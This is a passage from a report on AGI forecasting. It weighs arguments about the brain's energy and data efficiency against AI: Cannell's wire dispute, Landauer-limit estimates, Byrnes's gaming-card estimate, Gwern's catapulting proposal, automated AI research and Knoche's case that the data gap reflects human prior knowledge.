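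The dispute led to a small prize contest. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, the organiser, a layman, described DaemonicSigil's post as a retreat to exotic computers and found it unconvincing. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* announced the outcome in July 2023, after more than 100 comments. Four people won $150 each for bringing in new technical arguments, but the organiser did not rule on who was right. The winners included DaemonicSigil and spxtr, who had worked through the example of a thick coaxial cable that would lose less energy than Cannell's formula allows. The physicist Steven Byrnes won for his part in the debate, and Ege Erdil for pressing both sides to say exactly where they disagreed.

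The organiser had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view but ended up "much more skeptical", and now thought the tile model "seems likely invalid". He still thought many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in computer design were sensible. A coaxial cable is far too thick to fit on a chip, so the example disproves a general law but doesn't show how to build a better chip.

Another, more basic objection to the announcement was that a chip and a brain don't necessarily do equal work just because the chip's FLOP/s rating equals the brain's count of synaptic events. The rating measures the arithmetic a chip delivers, but the count doesn't measure outward performance. Byrnes and others also doubt that the wiring question matters much. A commenter in the contest's discussion thread thought it wasn't decisive, because even if a machine drew 1,000 times a brain's power, its electricity would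 still be affordable.

### Where the brain's energy goes

Neuroscience supports Cannell on one point, that communication uses a lot of energy. In *Ask an Expert* (Richardson, 2019), the Cambridge zoologist Simon Laughlin estimates from the mouse cortex that about three-quarters of the energy goes on signalling, most of it at synapses. Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, distinguish the energy a neuron uses for computation, meaning combining its inputs, from the energy it uses to send the result elsewhere. They count the energy in ATP, the molecule that powers cells, excluding the energy lost in making it from glucose.

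An earlier version of *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimated that the cortex uses 0.2 watts for computation and more than 20 times that for long-distance communication. The revised version puts the figures at 0.1 watts and 3.5 watts, a ratio of 35. If the revised figures are right, eliminating the energy used for computation would reduce the combined total by less than 3%. Nearly all the possible energy savings are in communication, which is why the argument about wires matters.

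However, Levy and Calvert also calculate that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times more energy per bit than the physical ideal. They still consider this energy use optimal once they account for the energy needed for communication. Sending a signal takes so much energy that it is worth using a little more to compute what to send. So evolution may have found the best design possible with living cells, salty fluid and membranes, even though computation in that design is still far from the physical limit.

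Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted also doubt that the brain is near the Landauer limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert observes that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to pass a single bit along its fibre, though other biological processes, such as building proteins, can be energy-efficient. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel says the brain's computation is very unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. He thinks nerves use extra energy partly because they are large systems with many moving parts and need redundancy.

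By contrast, in a theoretical model described in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Achieves 79% Energy Efficiency*, the brain computes at only 1.26 times the Landauer limit. At that rate, 20 watts would be enough to erase about 5 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith estimates that at most 10¹⁵ spikes pass through synapses each second, so each spike would have to involve about five million useful erasures. Without evidence that the brain uses that many, the model is a poor reason to think the brain is near the limit.

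### How much room physics and software leave

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in the Forethought research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate much more room for improvement beyond the brain's efficiency. They measure progress in effective compute, which counts better chips and better algorithms as if they were extra computation. They call the note rough and say they have limited confidence in its methods.

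| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bit erasures per joule at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10²⁰ | physical law |
| Erasures per FLOP | 10 | rough guess for 8-bit numbers |
| FLOP per joule at the limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | first figure divided by the second |
| FLOP per joule today | 10¹³ | approximate figure for 2025 chips |
| **Room for better chips** | **about 6.5 orders of magnitude** | ratio of the two figures above |
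| Computation in a human lifetime | 10²⁴ FLOP | uncertain estimate |
| Computation to train GPT-6 | 10²⁹ FLOP | extrapolation from earlier models |
| **Software gain needed to match the brain** | **about 5 orders of magnitude** | ratio, if each operation is equally useful |
| **Further software gain beyond the brain** | **4 to 12 orders of magnitude** | judgement |

The guess of ten erasures per FLOP counts the 8 bits discarded when an operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, plus a couple more for intermediate steps. It leaves out the energy needed for reliability and for moving data, which Cannell considers the two most important factors. The result is therefore an upper limit on the efficiency of conventional computers, and no one has a design that would approach it.

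On the same scale, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, almost six orders of magnitude below the ceiling. Yudkowsky's estimate of the gap was about the same. Much of the disagreement about how far the brain is from the limit is therefore about which limit to use. There is less disagreement about what engineers can do with present technology. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times more efficient. Cannell estimated that 2021 processors were 10 to 100 times short of their practical limit.

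The software estimate divides 10²⁹ FLOP for GPT-6 by 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime, which gives the five orders of magnitude. The note appeared before GPT-6 and assumed that it would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2. With Nesov's estimate of about 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, the gap is only three orders of magnitude. The figure for a human lifetime could also be a hundred times higher or lower.

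Only the range of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude bears on Cannell's claim, because it concerns improvement beyond the brain. Davidson and colleagues give several reasons for it. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Brains also have to grow, stay cool and fit inside a skull, and people can share what they know only through language. Some people are far more able than others whose brains are much the same, which suggests that evolution has not reached the best design. Adding both parts of the estimate gives 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

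These reasons make some improvement on the brain likely, but they don't show how large it would be. The upper end of the range is a hundred million times the lower, and the detailed argument for it was still unpublished when the note came out. Cannell interprets one piece of the evidence differently. He estimates that a person has about 10¹⁰ distinct moments of experience to train about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which fits the idea that brains get too little training. But he also estimates that a lifetime of experience contains about 10¹⁵ bits, as many as the synapses can store, so he thinks the brain is well matched to its task.

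### The cost of simulating a brain

Cannell expects AGI to be affordable. Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that present computer technology could never power a superintelligence. They use the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, to estimate how much less efficient computers are than brains.

The project's supercomputer used about 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons, and each simulated second of the animal's life took more than eight hours. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one the same way would take 2.7 gigawatts and still run about 30,000 times slower than real time. Stiefel and Coggan assume that a human brain uses 12 watts and calculate that it is 9 × 10⁸ times more efficient. They then multiply by 30,000 to account for the slowness and get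 2.7 × 10¹³. The first figure is wrong, because 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10⁸. The corrected total is about 7 × 10¹².

Their formula for a superintelligence multiplies the brain's power by this ratio, by the number of people whose combined intelligence it must exceed, and by three, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's:

12 W × (2.7 × 10¹³) × (8 × 10⁹) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ W

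The estimated power needed for a machine that only has to surpass one person is about 10¹⁵ watts, or 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. An AGI that only equals one person doesn't need the last factor in that estimate. Removing it and correcting the mistake lowers the estimate to about 8 × 10¹³ watts, still almost seventy times US capacity.

The conclusion therefore depends on the premise that a machine must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of the brain, not on the mistake. Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the biology exactly, but insist that the amount of computation must stay the same, and that networks of simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice". They accept that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of 1,000.

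Their own figures count against the premise. Running the human simulation at full speed would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP/s. By the Landauer limit, a 12-watt brain can erase at most about 4 × 10²¹ bits a second, a hundred times fewer. The brain cannot be doing all that computation in any ordinary sense, so most of it must come from the simulation method. Similarly, a program that tracked every electron in a pocket calculator would need a supercomputer to add two numbers.

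At the note's 10¹³ FLOP per joule, Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would require 100 watts for the arithmetic alone, and Cannell allows up to a kilowatt including data movement. The two approaches differ by about eleven orders of magnitude or more, almost entirely because of how much biological detail they assume a mind requires. Stiefel and Coggan don't count AI's successes in limited fields as evidence on this question. But AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics using simplified neurons on ordinary data-centre hardware, which makes it hard to maintain that every high-level ability needs the full biological detail.

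### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove mathematically that nobody can build a human-like mind by learning from data, because the computation needed grows explosively with the complexity of the situations it must handle. Their argument does not depend on energy. If they are right, any system that appears in the next few decades and seems human-like would be what they call a decoy.

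The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has better conditions than any real one. She can sample as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors or bias. She may use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet, and a program that does the job definitely exists. Her task is to find a program, no longer than her computer's memory allows, that satisfies

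probability of a human-like response ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the situation's description. If there are ten possible behaviours and a person might show two of them, random choice succeeds 20% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat 20% by a small margin ε, which may shrink as n grows, but not too fast. She doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

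Van Rooij and colleagues then use an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must say which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that, if a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory holds, this puzzle is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a reasonable time for large inputs.

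Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the examples from the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist. If it didn't, no perfect predictor would exist. Repeating this enough times would solve the puzzle quickly and reliably, which contradicts Hirahara's result. They conclude that no such learning method can exist.

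The flaw in the proof is that it switches examples halfway through. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. The proof requires it to work on any examples that a computer can generate quickly, including ones unrelated to people. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and fail on Hirahara's puzzle without contradiction. The proof does show that some patterns are too hard to learn from examples, but computer scientists have known this since the 1980s.

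Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would rule out tasks that neural networks have already learned. Every step works equally well if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of pictures that neural networks have learned to label. The reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones. It resembles the mistake of calling a particular puzzle hard because it belongs to a family that includes hard puzzles.

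Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can exploit. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. Learning methods also have built-in biases toward some patterns, and these can suit a task very well. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images. To prove that human behaviour is hard to learn, one would have to define it mathematically and show that it stays hard to learn for every such method. Guerzhoy doubts that this is feasible, but adds that nobody has proved the opposite either.

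If a person encrypts a message with a secret random key, no learner could predict the result without the key. But other people can't predict it either, so a learner's inability to do so would hardly count as a failure to reproduce human intelligence. Pointing to unpredictable behaviour of this kind would therefore do little to save the theorem.

Even a valid proof of this kind would leave part of the question open, because it concerns imitating people. A system that learns to write software or prove theorems by trial and reward need not respond to situations as a person would. It could be human-level in those fields, as this report uses the term, without passing Dr. Ingenia's test. Children also acquire human behaviour from limited experience, with whatever help evolution has given them. Anyone repairing the theorem would have to explain why engineers could not give a machine equally useful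 help.

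## The view that the brain proves a much cheaper AGI can be built

Every adult brain achieves general intelligence on 20 watts after one childhood. It must therefore contain a learning algorithm, broadly a procedure that turns experience into skill, that needs no more power or experience than that. A computer running the same procedure should learn about as well. Bouchard takes the gap between people and today's AI as a sign that AGI is distant, but others think it shows how much more efficient AGI will become once someone finds the procedure.

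Strictly, the brain proves only that living cells can achieve this efficiency. A procedure that suits slow, densely connected neurons might run badly on a graphics processor, and we can know that it exists without knowing how long it will take to find. The sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy, yet engineers have been trying to build fusion power stations since the 1950s.

Steven Byrnes, the physicist who took part in the dispute over Cannell's wires, has tried to answer both doubts. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He expects that training and running an AGI built around this core would each take about one gaming computer's graphics card.

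### Why the algorithm might be simple

Byrnes begins with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he treats the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random connections and accounts for most of what is special about human intelligence.

He also supports this with an argument from the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters, or less than a gigabyte of information, while a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. The genome is too small to specify the strength of every synapse, so it must encode rules for growing and learning that are short enough to fit. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people used the same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets.

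A short algorithm can still be hard to find. Even 1% of the genome holds about seven megabytes, as much as the text of a dozen novels. Byrnes accepts that nobody knows how the cortex works and that the dozens of theories about it contradict one another. One reader of his essay suspected that the cortex does much the same thing as a language model, and that the difference lies in other parts of the brain. If so, developers might only need to add something to existing models, and Byrnes would be wrong to expect a replacement.

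### A human-level mind on a gaming computer

The numbers come from an earlier essay by Byrnes, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He estimates a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card at the time, could run an AGI at human speed after engineers had spent a few years improving the software. He counts a system as AGI only if it can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

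Byrnes begins with Carlsmith's count of spikes passing through synapses but prefers the lower figure of 10¹⁴ synapses. He also allows 1 FLOP for each spike, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. That gives

10¹⁴ synapses × at most 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP = at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

The card can perform about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. It draws up to 450 watts, so this AGI would use roughly 20 times as much power as a brain.

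Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ very generous, because a programmer who understood the algorithm could write it directly for the chip instead of imitating neurons. He guesses, without giving a justification, that this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 100. His example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that reproduced the console perfectly was demanding even for a computer running a thousand times faster, but less exact programs played the same games in the 1990s on 25-megahertz machines. Those machines were still about eight times faster than the console, so moving the software to unfamiliar hardware still required extra speed.

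Memory is the weaker part of the estimate. At one byte per synapse, the brain would hold 100 terabytes, thousands of times more than a graphics card holds. Byrnes argues that people store far less. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model also has, such as grammar and celebrity gossip, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. At that density, the whole cortex would hold roughly 10 gigabytes, about what a person would accumulate by storing 100 bits every second for 25 years.

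In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so one card would not be enough if the true figure is near the new limit. Byrnes kept his original probabilities.

Cannell, who expects an AGI to need about 1,000 processors for their memory, made the more basic objection that a brain may save computation by spreading its knowledge over so many synapses, so compressing that knowledge would require more computation. Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't seem to be saving any. If a thought takes 0.3 seconds and a tenth of the cortex, it uses about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, ten times his figure for one pass through GPT-3. But this comparison assumes that one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes about as much as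 one human thought, which is hard to check. Another reader pointed out that a graphics card reaches its full speed only on dense blocks of multiplications. The brain's signals are sparse, so a network modelled on it might leave most of the card idle.

The training estimate depends on comparing the computation used for learning with the computation used for working. Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate that this ratio might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 20,000 times less than Nesov's estimate for pretraining the largest models of 2026. However, an AGI would have this low ratio only if it learned as a brain does.

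Byrnes also lists ways he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss a principle that saves the brain much computation, build AGI by brute force instead, and still not have found the principle years later. In that case, AGI as efficient as the brain would be possible, but the first AGI would need far more computation.

### The same gap, opposite forecasts

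Byrnes and Bouchard agree that language models learn too poorly to become AGI and that something fundamental is missing. Bouchard almost rules out AGI before the end of 2032. Byrnes, writing in the same year as Bouchard, said AGI would probably take 5 to 25 years but stressed that nobody really knows.

One reason for the difference is that they expect different amounts of work after the crucial discovery. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once a system of the new kind does anything impressive, researchers will need at most about 30 person-years to turn it into a superintelligence. He compares this to how a person can learn industrial design without anyone first redesigning the human brain. If he is right, the new approach could look unimportant until shortly before it succeeds, and its absence today is only weak evidence that it will still be absent in 2032.

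One objection is that a simple algorithm this valuable would already have been found. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he lists good ideas that could have come years earlier, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. The suitcase is a poor comparison, because no industry was spending billions of dollars a year on the problem. By Byrnes's own account, people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns. This suggests that the answer is hard to find, though it doesn't show that the answer is complicated.

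### What might be missing

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks evolution's main discovery may have been the brain's loss functions. A loss function is the formula that scores a learner's mistakes and so determines what it gets better at. In pretraining, a language model has essentially one, which scores how well it predicts the next token. Marblestone suggests the brain has many, for different regions and stages of development. Patel mentioned this idea in his June essay because it fits the size of the genome, which is too small to hold a trained network but could hold instructions about what to learn and when. It would also explain how a child could learn faster than a machine with a similar network. The idea doesn't specify what these loss functions are, though, and finding them could take a long time.

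A more detailed proposal is *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen drafted in 2024 and published in 2026. Language models can memorise whole pages of text after one reading, but they make elementary mistakes that no equally knowledgeable person would. People forget most of what they read, and almost all of their early childhood, yet they generalise well. Gwern thinks the two differences have the same cause. Training reduces a network's errors through many small adjustments, and the nearest good solution usually consists of memorised facts and statistical shortcuts. A simpler and more general solution may exist, but it is so different from the nearest one that small adjustments rarely lead to it.

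Small networks sometimes learn a general rule. In an experiment by OpenAI, a network learning arithmetic first memorised its examples and failed on new problems. Long after its errors on the examples had fallen to almost zero, it began to solve the new problems. Researchers call this grokking. It happens more readily if training also pushes the network's parameters towards small values, which penalises storing many separate facts and favours a single rule.

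Gwern wants to make this happen in a large language model by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Large steps would throw the network out of a memorised solution, and small ones would let it settle into a better one. The network would have more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, because Gwern believes that a lot of spare capacity creates smooth paths from one solution to another. The training text would be only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible so that memorising it would help little. With 100 trillion parameters, the network would have a million for every word, while the largest models of 2026 probably have at most about one for every token.

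Gwern suggests testing the idea on a small scale by training small language models on arithmetic, some in the usual way and some with the new learning-rate schedule, and comparing them on the hardest 0.1% of problems. The models trained with the new schedule might do worse on average, but their errors on the hard problems should fall faster with more training, until they overtake the others. Researchers could then look inside the networks for a genuine method of calculation. Another test would use adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to fool an image classifier. Gwern argues that most theories give no reason to expect an unusual learning-rate schedule to protect a small network against them, so a large improvement would be strong evidence for the idea.

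Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely", and the early evidence is discouraging. Goedecke's *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* mentions BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, which has produced no great leap in generalisation in four years. An experiment that trained a 9-billion-parameter model on limited data found no big jump either. Goedecke expects Gwern to answer that these models were far too small. That may be true, but a decisive experiment would then cost $3 billion to $10 billion, according to an AI model Goedecke consulted. The training run would also look like a failure for weeks or months before it succeeded, if it ever did.

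Patel's June essay contains a mathematical objection to relying on size. In a 2022 scaling law, one part of a model's error shrinks as the model grows, and another shrinks as it sees more data. With the published constants, even an infinitely large model would need about a tenth as much data as a model of the usual size, whereas people need thousands to millions of times less data than models do. Gwern replies that the law describes one way of training and is weak evidence about others. That is fair, but it also means that no measured trend supports the proposal.

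Some companies have made efficiency their goal. Flapping Airplanes launched in January 2026 with $180 million to develop models that learn from much less data. Unconventional AI, founded by the chip entrepreneur Naveen Rao, raised $475 million in December 2025 to build computers with something closer to the brain's energy efficiency. Both raised this money before they had a product, so the sums reflect investors' hopes rather than what the companies can do. Success at one company would not solve the other's problem, since today's training methods would still require trillions of tokens even on a chip as energy-efficient as a brain.

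### Leaving the search to AI

Automated researchers, rather than people, may find the missing algorithm. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson defends the leading companies' plan to leave the problem to them, and he expects them to design a learner at least as efficient as a person. He argues that this learner would need only as many recorded examples of a job as a human trainee, and that companies could gather these in a few months. This is his reply to the objection that every job would need its own huge store of examples.

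Such a learner would be developed in a data centre, so it might fail outside one. Davidson replies that learning algorithms transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks often transfer badly. The AlphaZero algorithm mastered both chess and Go, although a network it trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images and sound. These cases make transfer plausible. But AlphaZero learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself, so it shows that an algorithm can be general without being efficient.

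Forethought accepts that a shortage of data could delay the automation of AI research. Developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of how skilled researchers choose what to try. Even after AI systems match human researchers, Davidson expects them to learn less efficiently. They will know today's methods from millions of human-written explanations, but no such explanations will exist for the methods they invent. He calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". Better data will also be harder to produce once it has to surpass the work of the best human experts.

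Davidson thinks these obstacles will slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because they make every stage harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress would still speed up. But if the obstacles multiplied the first time by 1.5, the second by 2.25 and the third by 3.4, each advance would take about 18 months. Davidson gives reasons to expect a roughly constant proportional slowdown, but nobody has measured it. He also accepts that a shortage of computing power, as opposed to data, could prevent the acceleration.

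Patel now expects this route to work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he writes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and conceivably as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

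Patel changed his mind largely because of mathematics, where an AI system had just solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields of mathematics. He argues that this matters less in AI research, where companies care mainly about whether a new method works and much progress comes from persistently combining known ideas. He says a friend thinks researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did.

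One critic objected that AI research is hard to automate because someone must first define what counts as progress. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, also from November 2026, Patel lists measures that don't depend on any particular method, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a system that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. The video-game test measures sample efficiency directly, so an automated researcher could use it to compare thousands of possible algorithms. Patel still considers present systems narrow and says GPT-6 can't do his video editing.

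Patel also cites a study he helped fund, which compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. He concludes that AI can take over this work, because machine-learning researchers made most of the gains by filtering text and generating synthetic examples. But the result also weakens the case that an efficient learner is close, because if models improved mainly through better data, past progress is a poor guide to how fast anyone will find a better way to learn.

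In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that this kind of automation will produce a new kind of AI. He agrees that models will be superhuman at engineering large systems of graphics processors within a few years, and he thinks AI could automate research on network design and data selection for the current class of models in two to three years. He expects the cost of using AI to fall very quickly as a result. But he argues that faster experiments will not make the models "dramatically different in nature".

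Gwern's proposal shows why Lambert could be right. Automated researchers that kept only what improved their scores within a week would abandon a training run that showed no improvement for months. But cheaper engineering would let companies try many more improbable ideas, including Gwern's. Byrnes agrees with Lambert about present models. He expects them to help researchers as search engines and programming tools do, and thinks people will probably make the discovery themselves. That expectation was easier to defend in 2025, before AI systems were solving famous mathematical problems.

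### From possible to soon

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, it could still be near, because the timing depends on how new the paradigm has to be. He dates neural networks to the 1950s, modern deep learning to 2010, the transformer to 2017 and models that reason step by step to 2024. If the missing idea is about as big as step-by-step reasoning, a wait of a few years would be normal. If it has to replace neural networks altogether, this history is little help in estimating the wait. His argument counts against Bouchard's near-certainty, but it gives no reason to expect AGI soon.

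A better reason is that experiments using as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime have become cheap. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, one participant estimated in 2025 that this much computation, roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, cost about $200,000 and would cost around $30,000 five years later. Thousands of universities and start-ups could afford that. The same participant thought that, without the progress of language models, this consideration would justify at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

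Cotra observes that rich companies could already afford this before 2020, yet they still have not found a human-like learner, which counts against the view. Either the algorithm is hard to discover or the brain does more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate. However, the companies spent most of their money on scaling up familiar methods, so they did not search thoroughly for new ones.

How much automated research would help depends on what is missing. If Byrnes is right about the cost, a company with 100,000 graphics processors could train thousands of candidate learners at full human scale and discard the failures. If Gwern is right, a single full-scale attempt costs billions of dollars, and even a very good AI researcher would get only a few tries. Marblestone's loss functions might each take little compute to test alone, but the number of combinations is enormous.

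## The view that the data gap is mostly an unfair comparison

Samuel Knoche, who writes on LessWrong, argues in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) that most of the data gap comes from comparing experienced people with networks that start from nothing. He thinks Byrnes and Bouchard misread the gap when they take it as a sign that AI lacks something fundamental. He also thinks extensions of known methods could close most of the remaining gap, but would probably use more computation than today's systems do.

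### What the usual comparison leaves out

A network trained from scratch starts with random numbers. It has to learn that the world contains objects while it learns to steer around them. A person starting a new task already knows this, partly from evolution and partly from years of seeing, moving and talking. Knoche gives the example of a child who hears "zebra" while someone points at a striped animal. The child can already tell animals from other things, so only the label is new. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, suggests similar reasons why children learn language from so few words. They may have concepts before they have words, they can see and touch what people talk about, and other people respond to them.

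What children see is also data. Knoche estimates that an optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying 10 bits a second. He adds 20% for the second eye, which sees mostly the same things, and assumes that a child is awake for 200 million seconds before the age of 12:

10⁶ fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × (2 × 10⁸ seconds) = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That is about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text, at 4 bits per token. Patel, by contrast, estimates that everything a person senses by adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, about a thousand times less than a frontier model is trained on. There is no agreed way to convert sight into tokens, because much of the eye's signal repeats from one moment to the next.

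Brains are also larger than the networks people compare them with. Knoche counts about 150 trillion synapses, 15 times the rumoured parameter count of one of the largest models. Larger networks generally need less data to reach a given accuracy. An animal's lifespan limits how much it can experience, so evolution would tend to favour a big brain. AI developers have had plenty of text but limited computing power, so they have trained smaller networks on more data.

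For the same reason, developers have had little incentive to learn more from each document. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text, but new text has usually been more economical. Knoche cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write new documents related to those in its training set, then added the new documents to the training data. This gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given.

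Knoche sees less reason to think the brain has a better rule for adjusting its connections. Brains almost certainly do not use backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each connection in an artificial network contributed to an error. Neuroscientists have proposed alternatives, but these suit slow, noisy cells, and none has matched backpropagation in training the largest networks.

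### Taking away what people know, and building it into a machine

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on prior knowledge. They built a game in which a character has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. They then changed the graphics but kept the layout and rules, and recruited 120 people online to play each version without instructions.

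| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of dangers | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| The same confusing background, and no two platforms alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
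| Coloured blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the hardest version, players explored almost at random and many gave up. Many said that they could finish only by memorising the level.

The game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so the researchers tested one on a simpler game. The program needed about 4 million actions, whether or not the pictures made sense. People needed about 3,000 actions with ordinary pictures and 6,500 with confusing ones, so the confusing pictures reduced their advantage only from about 1,300 times to about 600. Hiding every cue in the harder game made people 11 times slower. If that had the same effect in the simpler game, the program would still need about 120 times as many actions as people.

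Even these players kept some prior knowledge, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they could barely finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Prior knowledge explains a large part of the gap in these games, but the experiment can't show whether it explains all of it.

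In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues took the opposite approach and built human-like knowledge into a program called EMPA. It starts with the assumptions that the world consists of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, and that objects affect each other only when they touch. EMPA looks for the rules that best explain what it has seen. It deliberately brings together kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch, and it plans by using the rules to simulate what would happen.

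The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games. People saw only coloured blocks, so the pictures offered no clues about what the objects were. The measure of efficiency rewarded completing more levels in fewer steps. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games and higher than people's on about two-thirds. DDQN, a well-known deep-learning program without this knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

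One reader of Knoche's essay objected that EMPA is not a neural network, so it reveals nothing about deep learning. Another replied that if a known method can match people once it has good priors, much of human efficiency must come from priors too. That is a reasonable inference for these games, but EMPA's priors suited them unusually well. The program received a list of objects and positions instead of an image, and it described rules in the same language the games' designers used. Good priors were also not enough on their own, since EMPA failed about as often as DDQN when the researchers made it explore at random.

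### Practising in imagination

People can also learn from imagined experience, by thinking through what would happen if they did something. A program can do something similar if it learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. AlphaStar learned StarCraft II without one, and Knoche estimates from its published training details that it played against itself for

12 training groups × 25,000 steps per second × 0.369 seconds of game time per step × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years.

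Bouchard's estimate of 60,000 years is more than four times higher, but on either figure AlphaStar needed more than a hundred lifetimes of play.

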